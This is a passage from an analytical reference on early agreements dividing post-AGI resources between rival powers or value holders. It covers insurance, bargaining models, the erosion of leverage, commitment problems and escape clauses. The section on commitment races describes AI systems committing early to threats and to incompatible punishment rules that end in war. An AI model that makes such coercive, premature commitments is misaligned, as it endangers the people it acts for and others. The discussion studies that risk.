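This holds even if one side is already well ahead. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 90% and is equally likely to move to 85% or 95%. A move to 85% would raise the surplus by about 1,470 units, but a move to 95% would lower it by about 2,330.

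Both sides should therefore prefer an early deal. For example, suppose they expect a later deal to give the United States either 70% or 30% of the resources, with equal probability. A deal for 50% now gives each side the same average share without the risk. More generally, if both sides are risk-averse and agree about the probabilities, they are better off settling now on the average of the terms they expect later.

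The two sides may disagree about their chances of winning. If each thought it had a 90% chance, each would insist on at least 3,981 units, and the surplus would shrink from 9,800 at even odds to about 2,040. If each put its own chance above about 92%, no division could satisfy both. Waiting might then help, because evidence could correct their overconfidence before the race was over.

### What delay costs if a deal stays possible

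The parties have 10,000 units to divide whenever they sign, but the surplus falls as the leader becomes able to demand more. The surplus measures how much the parties could spend on enforcement, or lose through continued rivalry, before a deal stopped being worthwhile. At even odds it is 98% of the total, and at 90:10 it is 60%.

To measure how much the parties themselves lose by delaying, suppose the odds are even now and either side is equally likely to pull ahead. The parties sign after the odds have moved and split the surplus equally, so each receives its certainty equivalent at that time plus half the surplus. The following figures are this reference's own calculations from Forethought's model. The fourth column gives the certainty equivalent, to each side today, of waiting for such a deal. The last column gives the risk of losing an even-odds deal altogether that would be as bad for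 each side as waiting.

| Odds when they sign | Leader gets | Other side gets | Worth to each side today | Equally costly risk of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 80:20 | 5,789 | 4,211 | 4,940 | 0.3% |
| 90:10 | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,590 | 2.2% |
| 95:5 | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 | 6.5% |
| 99:1 | 9,560 | 440 | 2,050 | 23% |
| No deal | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100% |

Waiting until the odds reach 90:10 reduces the surplus by 39%, but it reduces what the deal is worth to each side by only 8%. A 10% risk of losing the deal would reduce its worth from 5,000 to about 3,380, even if the odds stayed at 50:50. In this model, a moderate delay does far less damage than losing the deal, and most of the damage from delay comes when the outcome is nearly certain. The parties can therefore wait without losing much while the lead is uncertain, provided they can still reach and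 enforce a deal. "Early or never" is too strong a description of these results.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the leader settles for half of the surplus. If it could take the whole surplus at 90:10, the other side would receive only 2.5 units, and waiting would be worth about 160 to each side today, hardly better than no deal.

The second is logarithmic utility, which makes ending up with 1 unit a catastrophe. With the square-root utility used in the running example, a deal made once the odds reach 90:10 is worth about 4,000 to each side, valued from today, and no deal is worth 2,550. Letting the odds move that far is then as bad as a 37% risk of losing the deal, rather than a 2.2% risk. Parties who are less afraid of losing gain less from any deal, and delay removes a larger share of that gain. If utility were linear, insurance would never be of any benefit.

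### Learning who will win and learning what is right

Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what will become known anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery is learning something that stays hidden unless people investigate, such as the properties of a new alloy. Knowing early who will win a race between two powers is foreknowledge, while learning moral truths, if there are any, is discovery. People will therefore find out who is winning just by waiting, but they will learn about ethics only if they use the time to reflect.

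The two kinds of knowledge have different effects in the running example. Suppose two rivals hold theories A and B, each values a share s of the resources at √s, and each has an even chance of winning everything in a contest. An even division is worth 0.707 to each rival, while a contest has an expected value of 0.5 to each. The table compares the rivals with the single decider. As before, the numbers are invented.

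| What they learn before dividing | Value to the single decider | Value to each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.721 | 0.707 |
| Which theory is true | 1 | 0.707 |
| Who would win a contest | 0.721 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, we assume that the rivals keep their own values whatever they learn. In the last row, we assume that nobody can take the choice away from the single decider, so news about the contest makes no difference to her.

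To reach an agreement with a rival, a government that doubts its own values needs uncertainty about who will win the contest, but it doesn't need to stay uncertain about its values. It could agree on shares while the contest is open and then reflect on how to use its own share. If both sides later became convinced of the true theory of value, the early division would lose nothing by that theory's standards, because all the resources would serve it anyway. If neither changed its mind, only half of the resources would serve the true theory. Agreeing first works better the more likely the rivals' values are to converge afterward.

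Moral learning ends deals about moral stakes, because once Ava and Ben know whether totalism is correct, one of them has nothing to gain from trading. Partial learning also reduces the benefit. Suppose reflection has an 80% chance of ruling totalism out and otherwise raises its probability from 10% to 50%. If Ava waits for the result before trading in a large market, her expected impact is about 1.9 times what it would be without any trade, compared with 9.2 times if she trades first. This comparison, again the reference's own, leaves out anything else reflection might teach her about using resources well.

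Rivals may also want to learn because each expects to be proved right. OscarD, commenting on a forum summary by Forethought and finm (2026), *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, proposes that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence and let it work out what is good. He argues that each side sincerely expects sound moral reasoning to favour its own system, so both should find the plan more attractive than they would if they agreed about the likely result. He prefers this to dividing the universe into two camps, which he fears would bring war, threats and wasteful competition.

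Hirshleifer's example of a horse race shows why such plans need caution. Suppose a race costs $100 to stage, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners may still pay for the race because each is sure his horse will win. Similarly, two powers might agree to let reflection decide everything because each is overconfident that the verdict will favor it. Whichever was wrong would then have a strong reason to reject the verdict.

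### The veil of ignorance

Philosophers have long used ignorance to make agreements fair. *Original Position*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the best-known version, a thought experiment by John Rawls in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own characteristics, their place in society or their idea of what is good, so they cannot favour themselves. Rawls argues that they would protect equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged most.

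The economist John Harsanyi had already suggested a different version in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined someone judging a society as if she had an equal chance of being put in the place of any of its members. If she maximises expected utility, she will prefer the society with the highest average utility.

Forethought suggests that early deals resemble choices behind a veil of ignorance, since parties who do not know how they will fare want terms that would be good for them either way. The great-power model supports this comparison when the odds are even. Someone equally likely to be either power would split the resources equally whatever the odds, because an even split maximizes average logarithmic utility. Powers that divide the surplus equally reach the same result at 50:50, but the leader receives 70% at 90:10 and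 96% at 99:1. As the parties learn more, the terms depend more on power and less on impartiality.

Even at 50:50 odds, the United States and China would know which country they were and what they valued, both of which Rawls's veil of ignorance hides. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being any person, not any government. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if each person's utility were logarithmic, an observer who counted only those two countries would give China about four-fifths of the resources. An observer who counted everyone would give most of the resources to people in other countries.

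Rawls's agreement is also hypothetical. Some critics object that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anyone, and his defenders reply that its purpose is to clarify what justice requires, not to create new obligations. A real treaty between great powers would bind its signatories, but they would be included in the negotiations because of their strength, and their uncertainty about which of them would win does not make that starting point fair.

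A weaker principle, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto, may be enough to justify such a deal. Under this principle, one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. An early deal between two powers meets this condition only if outsiders would do no worse under it than under a race. That is plausible if the winner of a race would have given them nothing, but not if they could have won a share by playing the rivals off against each other.

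## Losing bargaining leverage while waiting

Two powers that put off an agreement may still be able to reach one later, but on terms that favour whichever has gained strength. The other party's gradual loss of leverage is called erosion. Erosion moves part of one party's share to the other, so only the party losing leverage has a reason to hurry. Both have a reason to hurry when the chance may expire, because expiry rules out any deal and harms them both.

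### How much reflection must add

Suppose the share a party could obtain shrinks at a rate g per year. After T years it is e^(−gT) times its original size. If value is linear in resources, reflection must multiply the worth of each unit by e^(gT) to make up for the loss. At 10% a year for ten years, that factor is about 2.7. If value grows with the square root of the share, the party loses less value, so the factor is e^(gT/2), or about 1.65 over the same period.

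To compare these factors with what reflection could add, suppose the decider in the running example is a government bargaining with a rival for a share of the resources. It will divide whatever it gets between theories A and B, and it places no value on the rival's share. Perfect reflection then raises the value of any given share by a factor of 1/0.721, or about 1.39. Waiting is worthwhile only if g is below (2/T) ln(V₁/V₀). As before, the numbers are invented.

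| Verdict is right | Reflection multiplies value by | Break-even erosion, 10 years of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.39 | 6.5% a year |
| 80% | 1.15 | 2.8% a year |
| 60% | 1.02 | 0.3% a year |

These rates are twice the break-even hazards for a window that leaves the decider with nothing when it closes. If value grows with the square root of the share, losing 10% of the share every year reduces expected value as much as a 5% annual risk of losing all of it.

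The rule applies only to reflection that must come before the parties settle their shares, not to later reflection on how to use those shares.

### A promise that the stronger side would break

A party that is gaining strength might ask for more time and promise to treat its rival fairly later, but the rival has good reason to doubt that promise.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions rational states can find a settlement they both prefer to a costly war, and that essentially two mechanisms explain why they sometimes fail. One is private information, since each side knows its own strength and has reasons to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself to keep an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both mechanisms to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far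 more capable than people, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state succeeds.

An invented example shows how a shift in power creates a commitment problem. Two sides have 10 units to divide this year and will have 100 more next year. A war would decide who owns everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting it. The declining side has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year.

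1. If they fight now, the declining side expects 0.6 × 110 − 10 = 56 units and the rising side expects 34.
2. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave the declining side 60 and the rising side 50.
3. At least 50 of the declining side's 60 units would have to come next year. By then the rising side could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would refuse to leave its rival more than 30.
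4. The declining side can therefore get at most 10 units now and 30 later. It expects more from fighting now.

A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the declining side's chance of winning fell from 60% to no lower than 36%, concessions could still satisfy it. The rising side could also compensate the declining side in advance for the shift if there were more than 50 units to hand over this year. When the two sides are dividing far-future resources, they have little to hand over in advance, because nearly everything at stake will arrive later.

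Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes the underlying difficulty this way: states cannot commit not to exploit greater power in the future. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes nobody can split are also commitment problems, not a separate cause of war. Two rivals could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war and none of the damage, but the loser might not accept the result.

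The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used similar reasoning to explain why ruling elites extended the vote. An elite facing a revolution can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know the elite may stop sharing once the threat has passed. The vote gives them power that lasts beyond the threat. A party whose strength is temporary should likewise ask for lasting control over how an agreement is enforced, since the other side may break a promise of generous shares once that party loses its leverage.

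Forethought suggests two arrangements that could provide such control. Rival powers could jointly build an enforcement body with its own military force, run by AI systems bound to uphold the agreement. They could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency, until each depended on the other. In the past, an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers would have been the most valuable thing for either to capture. Forethought hopes that tamper-proof AI systems could reduce the risk of capture, but nobody has built such an enforcer.

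### How the risk of breakdown sets the terms

Even if both sides would keep an agreement, they still have to choose one of the many that both prefer to no deal. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied a model in which parties take turns making offers and talks may collapse after any refusal.

Suppose they are dividing one unit, value is linear, and the parties would get b₁ and b₂ if talks collapsed. The chance of collapse after a refusal is ε. Party 1 keeps x when it makes the offer, and party 2 keeps y when it does. Each offers just enough for the other to accept:

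1 − x = εb₂ + (1 − ε)y

1 − y = εb₁ + (1 − ε)x

Solving these equations gives x = b₁ + (1 − b₁ − b₂)/(2 − ε). When ε is very small, each party receives what it would get if the talks collapsed, plus half of the surplus. If the talks are not at risk of collapse and the parties simply dislike delay, the more patient party does better.

Risk aversion changes the split, because a party that fears collapse more will concede more to avoid it. The parties then reach the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their utility gains relative to a collapse.

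In the great-power model of the previous section, this increases the loss from erosion. A leader with a 90% chance of winning gets 88% of the resources under the Nash solution, compared with 70% under an equal split of the surplus, because the other side has much more to fear from a collapse.

The next table shows this report's own calculations. As before, the odds are even today, each side is equally likely to pull ahead, and an immediate deal is worth 5,000 units to each side.

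| Odds when they sign | Leader's share if they split the surplus equally | Leader's share under the Nash solution | Worth of the Nash deal to each side today | Equally costly risk of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 58% | 78% | 4,110 | 5% |
| 90:10 | 70% | 88% | 3,190 | 11% |
| 95:5 | 82% | 94% | 2,420 | 19% |
| 99:1 | 96% | 98% | 1,230 | 36% |

Waiting until the odds reach 90:10 is now as bad as an 11% risk of losing an even-odds deal, rather than 2.2%. Moderate erosion is still much less harmful than expiry, but the gap is smaller than it was with the equal split.

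### Holding out and side payments

The expected surplus shrinks as the parties learn who is winning. Even so, Forethought finds that if the parties always split the surplus equally, the weaker side prefers an early deal and the stronger side has a reason to hold out.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 90% and will soon move to either 85% or 95%, with equal probability. An immediate deal gives the leader 6,989 units and the other side 3,011. Waiting is worth as much as a guaranteed 7,141 units to the leader and 2,630 to the other side, so the leader gains 152 units by waiting and the other side loses 381. If the other side offers the leader an extra 200 units to sign now, both do better than they would by waiting.

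Forethought bases this conclusion on the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will make any deal that benefits all of them. The weaker side can offer the leader enough to agree now because waiting would destroy more value than the leader would gain from it.

Whether the leader has a reason to hold out also depends on how the parties share the surplus. Under the Nash solution, the leader would receive 8,847 units now or expect the equivalent of 8,844 by waiting. It would gain nothing from delay, so the weaker side would not need to offer it extra to sign.

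Side payments may fail if the parties disagree about the odds. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 95%, the other side puts the leader's chance at 85%, and each expects the evidence to confirm its estimate before they sign. If they will then split the surplus equally, the leader expects 8,154 units from waiting and the other side expects 3,746. Together they expect 11,900 units from a total of 10,000, so no early division can give both sides as much as they expect from waiting.

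Payments must also be enforceable. In Forethought's example, each power controls only 10 units today, while the leader wants at least 152 extra units to sign early, so the weaker side can pay only by promising more of the future resources. The leader must trust it to keep that promise. If the weaker side later recovered, it would have a reason to break the promise.

### Why lasting agreements take longer

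Forethought's argument gives both powers a reason to sign early but does not determine which deal they will sign. At even odds, both would prefer any division between 1:99 and 99:1 to a race. Fearon showed in 1998 that having so much to bargain over can cause long delays.

In one model, two states bargain over two possible agreements, each favouring one of them. Both agreements are better than none, but each state holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. Once they agree, they must enforce the agreement by threatening to stop cooperating if either cheats. Enforcement is easier if the states care a lot about the future, because they lose more later by cheating. But each state's preferred agreement is then also worth more to it, and a year's delay matters less, so both hold out for longer.

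Let the agreements be worth x and y per year to the state that prefers x, and 1 − x and 1 − y to its rival. If c₁ and c₂ are the annual costs of having no agreement and r is the discount rate, the average delay in equilibria where neither side gives in at once is

(x − y)/(r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

With x = 1, y = 0 and costs of 5 each, the average delay is one year at a discount rate of 10% and ten years at 1%. In another version, neither state knows how costly delay is to the other, and the average delay is about 1/r, where r is the discount rate, or a hundred years at 1%. A division of galaxies could last for billions of years, so parties who cared about the whole period would have a strong incentive to hold out.

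The risk of expiry makes holding out more dangerous, but the parties may still fail to agree in time. An extension of Fearon's model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each side insists on 70% of the resources, delay does no other harm, and both get nothing if the window closes. In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate that makes its rival indifferent between giving in and holding out. If the annual hazard of the window closing is λ, that rate is 0.3λ/0.4, or 0.75λ. The window then has a 40% chance of closing before either side gives in. On average each side gets 30% of the resources, no more than if it had conceded at once, while an even split at the start would have given each 50%. The 40% figure does not depend on λ, because each side's rate of giving in rises in proportion to λ.

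Compromise could prevent much of this waste. Fearon assumes only two agreements are available. He notes that, in theory, parties who can offer any split and know each other's preferences usually agree at once. If they are uncertain about each other, some models still predict long delays, because parties hold out to prove that they can tolerate waiting. Economic theory does not settle whether to expect quick agreement or long delays.

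Fearon's historical evidence shows that a firm deadline can help. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the main concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Earlier deadlines set by the negotiators had achieved little. Studies of past talks also suggest that states argue more about terms than about cheating. But Fearon warns that this evidence may be biased, because states seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they do not expect to be able to enforce.

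His model also predicts that states will agree faster if the benefits last for only a short time. A temporary division might therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. But Forethought warns that a party that has grown stronger will demand better terms when a temporary deal ends. If both sides expect this, they may race to strengthen their positions before then, and the original agreement could collapse.

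### Racing to act first

A party may also stop bargaining and take the resources, for example by sending probes to other galaxies before its rivals do. Economists have studied a similar problem among firms that can invest in the same opportunity.

If two identical firms hold the same option and the first to use it takes everything, each wants to act just before the other. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, points out that they will then invest as soon as the project becomes profitable, so competition eliminates the value of waiting.

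Her own model is less extreme, because the firm that starts research first may not make the discovery first. Two firms can pay to begin research, and the first to make a discovery wins a patent whose value changes randomly. In one example, research breaks even when the patent is worth 3.25, but a firm with no rivals should wait until it is worth 5.20. When two firms compete, one starts at 3.48, so the required margin above break-even falls from 60% to 7%.

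When Weeds doubles the volatility of the patent's value, a firm with no rivals waits until the patent is worth 8.12, but two competing firms may both wait until it is worth 10.6. Each knows that if it starts, its rival will start at once, and neither wants to set off an expensive race too early. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay together until someone breaks away near the end. Waiting this long depends on each firm trusting the other to hold back. The firms could also settle into a worse equilibrium in which one starts at 4.11 because it fears that the other will.

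*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2005) explains why the first firm to invest often does so too soon. It cannot wait for the best moment, because its rival would take the lead before then, so it invests as soon as leading is as good as following. In the paper's example, more uncertainty can make the first firm invest earlier because the second firm's arrival raises the first firm's income, but this happens only at very low volatility. This effect is unlikely to apply to rivals for galaxies, who would rather have no competitor.

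How safely rivals for future resources can wait depends largely on how quickly they could respond to each other. If one side's launch would prompt an immediate launch by the other, both may hold back and use the time to reflect. But if one side could secure most of the resources before the other noticed, waiting would be dangerous for both. Monitoring can therefore make reflection safer even if the parties have not agreed how to divide the resources.

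### Racing to commit

A party can also gain leverage by being first to make a demand it cannot withdraw. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve or crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the prospect of losing leverage while waiting could push agents to bind themselves before they have thought carefully. He considers agents that look only at the consequences of their choices and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. All of these agents would benefit if they learned more before committing, but each can do better by committing first.

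A party that waits can lose leverage just by learning, even if nothing else changes in the meantime. Once it learns that a rival has made a commitment, it must take that commitment into account. If it had committed without knowing, the rival might have had to adapt instead, even if the rival had committed first.

If each side commits without knowing what the other has done, they may make incompatible demands. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying, but they define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into war.

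The disagreement need not be large. In the great-power model at 90:10 odds, the Nash solution gives the leader 88.5% of the resources and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 84.9%. If each side were committed to the rule that favours it, they would fight over less than 4% of the total.

One reply is that well-designed agents would not reward early commitments. Suppose two people can share $10 only if they agree, and one of them irrevocably demands $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, she can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for half. Committing earlier does not help him, because she treats any unfair demand this way, whenever he makes it.

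Under the same policy, an honest disagreement about fairness would create a small risk of conflict instead of certain war. If the leader demanded 88.5% and the other side thought 84.9% was fair, refusing a little over 5% of the time would be enough to remove the leader's gain from asking for more.

This reply works well in a simple game with an agreed scale of value, but its supporters do not know how to extend it to bargaining in general. It also does not protect against an agent that has already committed to punish anyone who resists. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that such an agent either is too simple to matter or has a more intelligent creator, who is the real party to the bargain.

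Kokotajlo worries mainly that AI systems could bind themselves early, before they are wise enough to choose good commitments. He describes his argument as tentative and does not claim that disastrous commitments are likely. AI systems could reduce the danger by working out what they value and consider fair before studying what their rivals have committed to, because this reflection does not expose them to threats.

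## Commitments that keep part of the choice open

Besides fixing every share now or leaving every share open, a decider can settle part of the division now and the rest after reflection, or settle all of it now on terms that allow later changes.

### A guaranteed minimum

Suppose the decider in the running example promises each theory 10% of the resources now and leaves the other 80% undivided until reflection ends. As before, reflection is perfect and the numbers are invented.

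If the window is still open when reflection ends, she gives the 80% to the true theory, which then has 90%. This is worth √0.9, or 0.949, which is less than 1 because the false theory keeps its 10%. If the window closes first, the two sides fight over the 80% with even odds, so the true theory ends up with either 90% or 10%. The average value is ½(√0.9 + √0.1), or 0.632.

With a survival probability of q, the partial commitment is worth

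0.949q + 0.632(1 − q) = 0.632 + 0.316q

Committing fully is worth 0.721, and waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.5q.

1. The partial commitment beats full commitment if 0.632 + 0.316q > 0.721, so q must be above about 0.28.
2. It beats waiting if 0.632 + 0.316q > 0.5 + 0.5q. This simplifies to 0.132 > 0.184q, so q must be below about 0.72.

At a survival probability of 50%, for example, it is worth 0.791, compared with 0.75 for waiting and 0.721 for committing. It does well because of diminishing returns. Raising the true theory's share from nothing to 10% adds 0.316, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 0.051, so the guarantee protects against a large loss by accepting a small one.

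The decider can do better still by choosing the minimums to suit the risk. Let a be the minimum for theory A and b the minimum for theory B. The best choices satisfy

a/(1 − a) = (0.6(1 − q)/(0.4(1 + q)))²

b/(1 − b) = (0.4(1 − q)/(0.6(1 + q)))²

| Survival probability | Commit fully | Wait | 10% each | Best minimums (A, B) | Value with best minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.721 | 0.550 | 0.664 | 60%, 23% | 0.724 |
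| 30% | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.727 | 39%, 11% | 0.749 |
| 50% | 0.721 | 0.750 | 0.791 | 20%, 5% | 0.796 |
| 70% | 0.721 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 7%, 1% | 0.865 |
| 90% | 0.721 | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.6%, 0.1% | 0.952 |

With square-root value, promising A a share is better than promising everything or nothing whenever the window might survive or close. The advantage is largest in the middle of the range and almost disappears near the ends. With linear value, a partial commitment never beats both extremes, because each extra percent promised to A is worth as much as the last. The decider should promise A everything if q is below 0.2 and nothing if q is higher.

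All these figures assume that the minimum holds even after the window closes, when one side may be strong enough to ignore it. At a survival probability of 50%, promising each side 10% is better than waiting only if the promise has at least a 39% chance of being kept after the window closes.

A small guarantee may be easier to keep than an equal division because the winner gains less by breaking it. In the great-power model, if the winner of a race must leave the loser 1,000 of the 10,000 units, an even-odds race is worth as much to each side as receiving 3,000 units for certain, compared with 100 without the guarantee. An even division would give each side 5,000, so the guarantee provides more than half of that improvement. Breaking the guarantee would raise the winner's utility by 0.046, compared with 0.301 for breaking an even division, so a much weaker penalty could deter the winner.

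In a comment on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), OscarD agrees that the United States and China would gain by preserving "some minimum amount of future influence" for each. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues similarly that a leading country should much prefer 80% of a very large total to an 80% chance of all of it. If the whole total has a value of 1 and value rises with the square root of resources, the guaranteed share is worth 0.894 and the gamble 0.8, whereas both are worth 0.8 if value is linear.

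### Fixing shares but not their use

A division can settle who owns what and leave each owner to decide later what to do with it. For this reason, Forethought suggests limiting early deals to ownership. Christiano's proposal to separate deliberation from competition has a similar aim. In his version, two people let AI systems earn money and protect them while they decide at their own pace what they want, and then direct the systems accordingly. The two sides keep competing in the meantime, whereas a fixed division would settle the result in advance.

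To see how much of the choice this keeps open, suppose that the decider gives 69% to a group that believes A and 31% to a group that believes B. Both groups then reflect. The group that is right keeps its view, and the group that is wrong changes its mind with probability r. If it does, all the resources serve the true theory. The commitment is therefore worth

0.721 + 0.279r

A commitment that keeps part of the choice open obtains a fraction r of the value of perfect reflection, with no risk that the window will close. If r is 0.5, the commitment is worth 0.861, and waiting is better only if the window has at least a 72% chance of surviving. If the groups never change their minds, the required chance is 44%, as before.

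But the decider gives up the power to move resources away from a group that remains wrong, and to prevent harmful uses that the agreement doesn't forbid. Forethought mentions restrictions on building weapons and on other acts that outsiders would regard as grave wrongs. People would have to write such restrictions before they had finished reflecting, which is what leaving use undecided was meant to avoid.

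Christiano also worries that if people keep their shares however badly they deliberate, communities with poor judgement will never lose influence to more careful ones. He still favours separation on balance.

Owners must also be able to act on their conclusions after settlers have left for other stars. Christiano thinks each owner could place a trusted delegate on every ship, perhaps a copy of the mind that would have deliberated at home. Owners could instead send the ships ahead and transmit instructions later. One commenter proposed making ships obey only messages signed with a secret code, but doubted that bargaining partners could check how a ship would respond.

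Christiano also doubts that people could understand space settlement well enough to write acceptable terms for a division in advance. He would rather they all agreed to defer to a process of deliberation that is flexible enough to handle surprises.

### Expiry dates and staged renegotiation

A division could also bind people for a limited time. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless someone renews them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution should expire after 19 years. The limit could be a number of years or an amount of computation. A computation limit would arrive sooner if AI made events move faster.

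Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its founders started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Forethought credits the interim terms with helping to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The Antarctic Treaty is a weaker example. Forethought suggests that providing for a review after 30 years may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But the treaty does not expire. According to the English text in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt GBl DDR Teil 2 1975* (1975), a review takes place only if one of the parties entitled to attend the regular treaty meetings requests it.

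*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) came into force in June 1961, so the parties could first request a review in 1991. Even this limited provision caused uncertainty as the date approached. The foreword to Klotz's study of American policy in Antarctica warned that the treaty could face major revision in 1991 and "possibly even elimination", but the treaty is still in force.

An expiry date limits both the loss from a mistake and the insurance an agreement provides. Suppose two powers sign an even division that lapses once one has a 90% chance of winning a race. They would then renegotiate on terms that favour the leader. Under the Nash solution, that later deal is worth 3,190 units to each side today, compared with 5,000 for a permanent even division.

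A permanent minimum can reduce this loss. If the original treaty guaranteed each side at least 30% whatever they agreed later, a 70/30 renegotiation would be worth √(7,000 × 3,000), or about 4,580 units, to each side today. The powers could still revise the split of the other 40% as they learned more. The leader would also gain less from a better bargaining position, so both sides would have less reason to race before the treaty expired.

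Forethought also suggests agreements that take effect only when a set condition is met. A norm against claiming space resources might begin only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws could make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Terms like these bind people to leave the division open, so they are useful to a decider whose main fear is that settlement will end the chance to choose one. A country that expected to lead in space would have the most to lose by accepting them.

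### Signing before understanding

The main objection to early deals is that people would make them before they were wise enough to judge them. Forethought compares the signatories to children, who cannot legally marry, take on debt or sign long employment contracts. Someone might give up a claim to future resources because she could not imagine needing more than she has now, and later discover many uses for them. If AI had replaced most human work by then, she might have no way to earn the claim back.

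The objection concerns people who reasoned poorly even given what they could have known when they signed. This differs from ordinary regret about a gamble. A person who buys fire insurance may regret the premium if her house never burns, but her decision was still sound.

Forethought gives the example of Russia's voucher privatisation in the early 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. According to Forethought, most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders became extremely rich.

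The surviving figures support only part of this account. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* puts the face value of each voucher at about $25. People could exchange a voucher for shares in their employer, use it to bid for other companies at auction or put it into an investment fund. In June 1994, the scheme's last month, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported the following.

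| What people did with their vouchers | Share of Russians |
|---|---|
| Invested them | 46% |
| Sold them for cash | 30% |
| Gave them away | 12% |
| Had not yet used them | 12% |

More people invested their vouchers than sold them, although many who invested also did badly. Some unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the money.

The scheme's design also favoured insiders. In *Russia*, a World Bank collection that treats the programme as a success, Lieberman and Nellis (1995) explain that the reformers offered workers and managers free or cheap shares so that they would not block it. About 40 million people became shareholders, but ownership passed mainly to insiders.

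Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, and in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they try to explain why it disappointed them. They blame self-dealing, in which managers and controlling shareholders profit at the company's expense. The auctions were "moderately honest", they write, but gave control to managers.

In a later scheme, well-connected bankers acquired stakes in large state companies. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) finds that this scheme, which critics often blame for the rise in inequality, explains only a small part of it, and that Soviet-era managers benefited most. The paper agrees that the scheme appeared corrupt.

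Better understanding would therefore have helped many Russians, but managers could still have diverted profits from people who had kept their shares. A claim on a distant galaxy could lose its value in the same way if whoever ran the settlement controlled its output.

Forethought proposes a demanding test of understanding for anyone who wants to make an early deal. People already disagree about how demanding such tests should be for euthanasia or organ donation. Also, only people who could pass the test would benefit from these deals, and they might be the same wealthy and well-connected people who already understood the claims best.

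Caps require less judgement about individuals. Limiting how much of their claim people can pledge protects them from losing all of it, and limiting how much anyone can own reduces concentration of ownership. In Russia, a limit on sales would have protected people who needed cash, and a limit on ownership would have constrained insiders.

The share of a deal's benefit that remains under a cap depends on why the parties are trading. For the two agents who each had an even chance of owning 100 units or 25, pooling everything raised expected utility from 7.5 to 7.91. If the richer agent can transfer at most 10% of its units, they end up with 90 and 35, and expected utility is 7.70. The transfer is less than a third of its original size, but the agents keep about half of the gain.

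Ava, who was betting on totalism, loses much more. If she may pledge only 10% of what she would otherwise own, trading in a large market multiplies her expected impact by 1.8 instead of 9.2. Her values are linear, so a tenth of the trade gives her a tenth of the gain. Caps therefore work better for people who want insurance than for people who want to bet on their moral views.

### Escape clauses and credibility

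Courts can already release people from contracts made under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought suggests wider grounds for cancelling early deals. For instance, the parties might agree that a future AI model could void their deal if it judged the deal badly conceived. Forethought considers this an easy improvement when it is voluntary, but notes that the people most likely to make disastrous deals may not include such a clause. A government could make the clause compulsory.

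An escape clause makes a commitment safer to sign but also reduces its value. An insurance deal is meant to bind whichever party turns out to be lucky, so it protects nobody if that party can leave by claiming that it misunderstood the terms.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the decider in the running example adds a clause to her 69/31 division. Let g be the chance that an arbiter uses the clause properly after reflection and gives everything to the true theory. Let x be the chance that the stronger side abuses it to restart the contest. The commitment is then worth

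0.721 + 0.279g − 0.221x

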